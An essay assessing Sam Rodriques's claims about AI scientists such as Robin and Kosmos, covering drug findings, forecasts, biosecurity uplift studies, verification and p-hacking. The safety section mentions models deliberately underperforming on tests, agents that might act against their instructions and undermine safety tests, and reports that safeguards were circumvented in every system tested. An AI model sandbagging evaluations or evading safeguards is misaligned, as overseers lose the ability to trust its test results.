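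Critics objected that the idea was obvious. Other scientists had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, and Robin's search had turned up a paper in which Y-27632 helped retinal cells take up debris. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White welcomed the complaint that the idea was "obvious in retrospect", because it meant that people believed the result. The team said that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed these drugs for the dry form before, but conceded that this was no "move-37" moment, a reference to a startling move in AlphaGo's 2016 victory over a Go champion. Robin connected facts that were already in the literature, which is where Rodriques has always said AI should help first. The objection therefore weakens the grander descriptions of Robin more than it weakens his basic case.

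The *Nature* version adds tests in primary human retinal stem cells and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock. Nobody has given KL001 to a human. The researchers had not tested either drug in patients with the disease, and Nature Asia reports that they caution both still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. The project took two and a half months from the idea of Robin to the submission of the first paper. It is a good example of Rodriques's own argument about trials. He told Hard Fork that the real win for companies designing antibodies with AI will come when regulators approve one for use in people, and Robin has not yet met that standard.

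### His other forecasts

Rodriques told Freethink in November 2024 that AI could make "really high-quality discoveries" within two to three years, which means between last month and November 2027. AI has already done so in mathematics. In biology, the best candidates from his own organisations are Robin's drugs and the flippase hypothesis, which are promising but haven't been confirmed in patients. He didn't say what would count as "high-quality", so his supporters and critics could both claim to be right.

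In the same interview he said he was "reasonably confident" that AI would make Nobel-worthy discoveries by 2050, most easily in biology and machine learning. He said this could fail only if AI stopped improving and nobody could fix it. There has been no sign of such a stall in the two years since, and 2050 now looks cautious.

His judgement on mathematics has held up less well. Asked on Hard Fork whether AI-written proofs were overhyped or underhyped, he said "probably overhyped". By August 2026, according to Zitnik, programs that generate and score large numbers of candidate answers had improved the bounds (the proven limits on an unknown quantity) in problems that had been open for decades. Rodriques had not denied that AI would become good at proofs, and he expected the skill to have effects elsewhere. He doubted that the proofs themselves were useful, and better bounds on old problems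 don't show whether they are. But the hype was mostly about what AI would be able to prove, and that hype was justified.

His boldest forecast was that by 2026 or 2027, agents like his would generate most of the scientific community's high-quality hypotheses. He admitted on Hard Fork that when he first said this, in 2024, he thought he was overhyping it, and joked that he needed some hype. By the end of 2025 he thought it might come true, though 2026 would be ambitious. No one has yet counted how many good hypotheses come from humans and how many from machines, so it may never be clear whether he was right.

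Zitnik describes a way of working in which scientists would choose which experiments to pursue and AI would keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis it tested. With enough records, someone could compare how often human and machine hypotheses pass their tests.

Rodriques also told Hard Fork that agents would start to "infiltrate" labs in 2026, though he expected most labs to carry on as before for a while. Pfizer agreed in October to use Kosmos across its drug research and development, according to a news item on Simplify, which fits the first prediction. But one large drug company is weak evidence about ordinary university labs. He thought habits there would change slowly because biologists seldom know exactly why an experiment works and prefer to stick with methods that already work.

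## What does he say about misuse, and what does he leave to human scientists?

Rodriques accepts that an AI scientist could help someone do harm, but thinks the need for a laboratory is a strong protection for now. He gave his fullest answer in November 2024, when Freethink asked about biological weapons and how he would prevent such uses. He said he "certainly" had concerns in the long run, because powerful technologies can fall into the wrong hands. He added that FutureHouse was "relatively diligent" about working with the right people and evaluated its models for danger before releasing them. In the short term, he said, anyone wanting to do something dangerous in biology would still need "a pretty good wet lab and reagents".

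Four months later, Duoto asked what misleading assumptions people make about FutureHouse, and Rodriques brought up biosecurity himself. He said some people assume that what he is building will be dangerous, and he likes to remind them that in biology "you have to bring things into the world". But he conceded that FutureHouse's goal is to manipulate human biology to cure disease, and that anyone who can do that can also create very dangerous things. "We think about it a lot," he said. He didn't explain what that thinking had led to before Duoto moved on to progress in lab automation.

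His concession means he can't make the system safe just by leaving out dangerous knowledge. An AI scientist without that knowledge would probably be of little use in medicine. So safety has to depend on who can use the system, which requests it refuses, and how hard it is to turn its advice into something physical.

### Does the wet-lab barrier hold?

Rodriques was talking about access to a lab, but a person with access also has to be able to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of that ability. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little lab experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks modelled on work in virology. They received materials, safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but no instruction in the lab work. Half had only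 the internet, and the other half also had the best AI models of the time, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

That result favours Rodriques, since nearly everyone failed even with a free lab. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight handicap) to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

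Later work changed the explanation for the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chat logs and notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and RAND, a research organisation. They looked closely at choosing the right materials, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and only 12 of them went on to succeed, so clumsy lab work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and only 29 took a workable plan into the lab. Of those 29, 41 percent succeeded, compared with 21 percent of the original 56. They may have been more able to begin with, so the figure is probably too high for novices in general. Still, the AI had often given bad advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the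 same mistakes.

The evidence that AI helps with work done on a computer is much stronger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a workable plan for one kind of virology experiment by 4.7. The institute adds that novices with AI have succeeded at hard lab tasks in its internal studies, but it gives no success rates.

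Rodriques's argument was therefore reasonable when he made it, and he limited it to the short term. Two years later it is weaker, because part of the apparent barrier was bad advice from the models, and the models are improving. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic lab skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's inexperience. None of these studies tests the part of his argument about access, because everyone in the trial had a lab. That part depends on how carefully laboratories and suppliers check who they deal with.

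The barrier also does little to stop a trained biologist who already works in a good lab. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours, a podcast on global risks, that the response to biological risk from AI has focused on the wrong threat actors. All three studies with published figures tested novices, so they don't measure how much AI would help an expert with lab work.

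Rodriques's own plans would weaken the barrier further. The general-purpose robots he hopes for could run experiments for scientists, but also for people without a scientist's skills. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) points out that automated labs already reduce the hands-on expertise their users need, but nobody has shown novices doing dangerous work with one.

### Safety tests and unasked questions

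Rodriques did not tell Freethink what FutureHouse's danger tests involve, who runs them or what result would stop a release. A brief search found no published safety evaluation of PaperQA2, Robin or Kosmos. One may exist, but for now outsiders must rely mostly on his word. FutureHouse and Edison could publish results without giving away anything harmful, as UK AISI does by reporting scores while keeping the details of its high-risk tasks secret.

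Kosmos runs partly on other companies' models, so it may benefit from those companies' safeguards. These have improved, at least against biological misuse. UK AISI needed ten minutes of expert effort to get round the safeguards on one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. But it has found a way round the safeguards in every system it has tested. A test of the underlying model is also weak evidence about an agent built on it, which can search databases, run code and work for hours. And FutureHouse released PaperQA2 as open-source software, so it can't withdraw the agent if someone later finds a dangerous use for it.

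Interviewers have rarely pressed him on any of this. The hosts of Hard Fork did not ask about misuse, and the show notes for Gradient Dissent don't list it as a topic, though it could have come up in the 75-minute conversation.

The interviewers at Freethink, Duoto and Hard Fork did not ask about agents that act against their users' intentions. Rodriques came closest to the subject on Hard Fork, when he said that AI systems tend to "go off the rails" on long tasks. He meant that they forget what they are doing, and Kosmos's shared record is a sensible remedy for that. The record would not necessarily help if an agent remembered its instructions but did something else. Such an agent could also undermine the safety tests he described. UK AISI found that some models can deliberately do badly on a test when told to, though by late 2025 it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

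### What people would still decide

When Freethink asked him to describe a fully automated lab, Rodriques imagined people at laptops with many AI workers running in parallel. The AI might suggest five really good directions, and a person would choose one. He gave two reasons for leaving that choice to people. He calls himself a humanist and sees AI as a tool for furthering the cause of humanity, so people should decide what it is for. He also said resources will always be limited, and that FutureHouse was already running experiments that could cost $100,000 in AI use alone.

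The cost argument shows that somebody has to choose, but an AI could in principle allocate a budget too. His case for keeping people in charge therefore depends on his humanism, which is a view about who ought to decide and wouldn't change if AI became better at deciding.

AI doesn't seem to be better at present. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from laboratory records, giving them the evidence available at the time and asking them to commit to a next step. The test comes from Gamow Labs and is separate from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. Each answer was graded on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the lab actually decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. A lab's decision isn't always the best one, so some of the lost marks may reflect reasonable disagreement. The agents were good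 at interpreting earlier experiments, and their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed.

This fits what Rodriques told *TIME*, which MIT Media Lab's *Alum Sam Rodriques named to Time100 AI 2025 List* repeats. He said scientists will be like today's professors, whose graduate students go away, do some work and come back with it, except that "every scientist will have their own lab of agents". A good supervisor often contributes the kind of short remark that helped the agents in LabBench. The agents may need such remarks because, as Rodriques told Duoto, there are almost no recordings of how scientists talk about their work. He considers such data crucial for building a human-level AI scientist.

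He also expects people to keep writing review articles, even when anyone can ask an AI for one on any topic. He told Freethink that he would still want to know what George Church, the Harvard geneticist, thinks about DNA sequencing.

The comparison with professors leaves out their training. They first spend years as graduate students, doing much of the work that Rodriques wants to hand to agents and learning to recognise a bad result. The Gradient Dissent show notes list "whether we'll need human scientists in 20 years" as a topic but don't give his answer.

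### Checking the work

Rodriques thinks scientists should treat an AI's findings as they would a colleague's. When Duoto asked how anyone could trust an agent that sounds authoritative, Rodriques replied that people sound authoritative too, and a scientist has to think about whether they are right. He suspected that those who trust models without thinking also trust other people without question. On Hard Fork, he said that anyone publishing a paper had "damn well" better check it, whoever did the work.

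This advice is good for experts but much less useful for beginners, because checking an answer often takes the same knowledge as producing it. Many of the novices in the 2025 trial acted on the AI's bad advice in the lab, and they could hardly have been expected to notice the mistakes. A scientist who uses Kosmos to explore an unfamiliar field has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Rodriques said on Hard Fork that checking work is always much faster than producing it. That is usually true for a calculation or a citation, because a reader can rerun the code or open the paper. But the reports from a typical Kosmos run contain 75 to 100 claims in all. At an optimistic ten minutes per claim, checking them all would take between 12 and 17 hours. Rodriques is right that this is far less than the months a person might have needed to do the research. However, it is at least as long as Kosmos itself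 usually takes, and it uses a scientist's time. As AI gets faster, checking will take up a larger share of the work.

Some claims can only be checked by experiment. Rodriques told Freethink that experiments are science's "oracle", which brings in outside information and stops an AI from learning from its own nonsense. He was wary of replacing them with simulations, because the AI would then learn about the simulator. Kosmos can propose in a day why ageing neurons die, but biologists may need months or years of experiments to find out whether it is right.

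Omissions are even harder to catch. A reader can check every sentence of a report and still not know that it leaves out the most important result, unless they redo much of the data analysis. Rodriques himself has complained, in an essay that Duoto quotes, that the biomedical literature is "unreliable by omission".

Current models do seem prone to it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings, reused existing ideas and tended to settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have AI do the checking.

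Epoch studies trends in AI, so its tasks differ from a biologist's. The models are also improving quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models averaged 65 percent of the marks. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. Even so, deciding which results matter is still one of the most useful things a scientist can do with a Kosmos report.

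### A remedy for p-hacking

Rodriques hopes AI will make science more reliable. He told Freethink that results in biology fail to hold up either because something went wrong in the wet lab or because someone analysed the data badly. He said incompetence and ordinary variability are more common causes than fraud. He thinks bad analysis is the easier problem because AI can reanalyse the data when a paper's results look doubtful, which people ought to do but never have time for.

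He gave Duoto the example of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one looks significant. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. One test of a non-existent effect has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, and someone who reports only that result will seem to have found a real effect.

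His remedy is to have an agent run 100 analyses and report all the p-values. If there is no effect, the values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about five below 0.05. If the effect is real and the analyses are good at detecting it, many more will be close to zero. Psychologists already use a similar method called multiverse analysis, in which they run every reasonable version of an analysis and show all the results.

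But 100 analyses of one data set are not independent. If the sample happens to be unusual, many of them will go wrong together. With independent tests and no real effect, the number of significant results out of 100 averages five, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so 20 would be extraordinary. If the outcomes of any two analyses (significant or not) have a correlation of 0.5, the average is still five, but the standard deviation rises to about 15.5, and 20 significant results are weak evidence of a real effect. Rodriques anticipated this, and said the distribution is especially informative if you know how correlated the tests are.

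One way to deal with the correlation is to shuffle the data. In an experiment on mice, for example, the agent could randomly reassign which mice count as treated, rerun all 100 analyses, and repeat this a thousand times. Shuffling removes any real effect of the treatment but leaves the analyses about as correlated as before. The researcher can then see how often chance alone produces as many significant results as the real data did. Software can do this easily once the code exists, though it would be tedious for a person.

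His remedy also works only if people report every run. If each of the 166 or so data analyses in a Kosmos run tested one non-existent effect, about eight would look significant by chance. Edison's staff often run the whole system several times, and someone who did that could publish only the best run. The remedy would have been worth trying on Kosmos's diabetes finding, which rested partly on one borderline p-value.

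Rodriques told Duoto that with systematic analysis at scale, p-hacking is "no longer an issue". That is too strong, because AI makes p-hacking easier as well as honest reporting. Journals could require a complete log of an agent's analyses, which people seldom keep but software can record automatically. Even a complete log would not reveal bad data. If a faulty gasket has contaminated the cells, 100 analyses may all give the same wrong answer. Rodriques also admits that invented data would be as hard for a model to detect as for a person.

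### Accidents, beginners and habits

The Hard Fork hosts asked whether AI would preserve the lucky accidents behind discoveries such as penicillin, which began with mould contaminating a dish of bacteria. Rodriques said nobody really knows yet, but his intuition was that it would, because there will still be mistakes. He added that first-year graduate students "have no idea what to do" and so try random things that no expert would think of, which he considers a huge source of scientific progress.

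A year earlier he had told Freethink that AI might "systematize the process of accidents". He argued that a model that could produce 100,000 ideas might well have included Einstein's idea that the speed of light is the same for every observer, and that if it could also analyse them all, it would recognise the one that works. Generating the ideas is probably the easier part. Contaminated dishes were common in 1928, and discovering penicillin also required Alexander Fleming to notice that the bacteria near the mould were dying. Epoch's models lacked this ability to notice what matters, so for now, if AI produced more accidents, more people would have to look through them.

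Experienced biologists are much more cautious than their students. Rodriques said on Hard Fork that they inherit protocols with far too many details to test every one. Their caution is sensible when a failed experiment can waste months, but it slows the spread of new tools. At the end of 2025 he thought people would be shocked by how little AI had changed most labs. He expected labs to adopt AI fastest for literature searches and for coding, which had long held back biologists who couldn't program. He said systems like Kosmos would take longer because scientists adopt such tools when they see other people getting great results with them.
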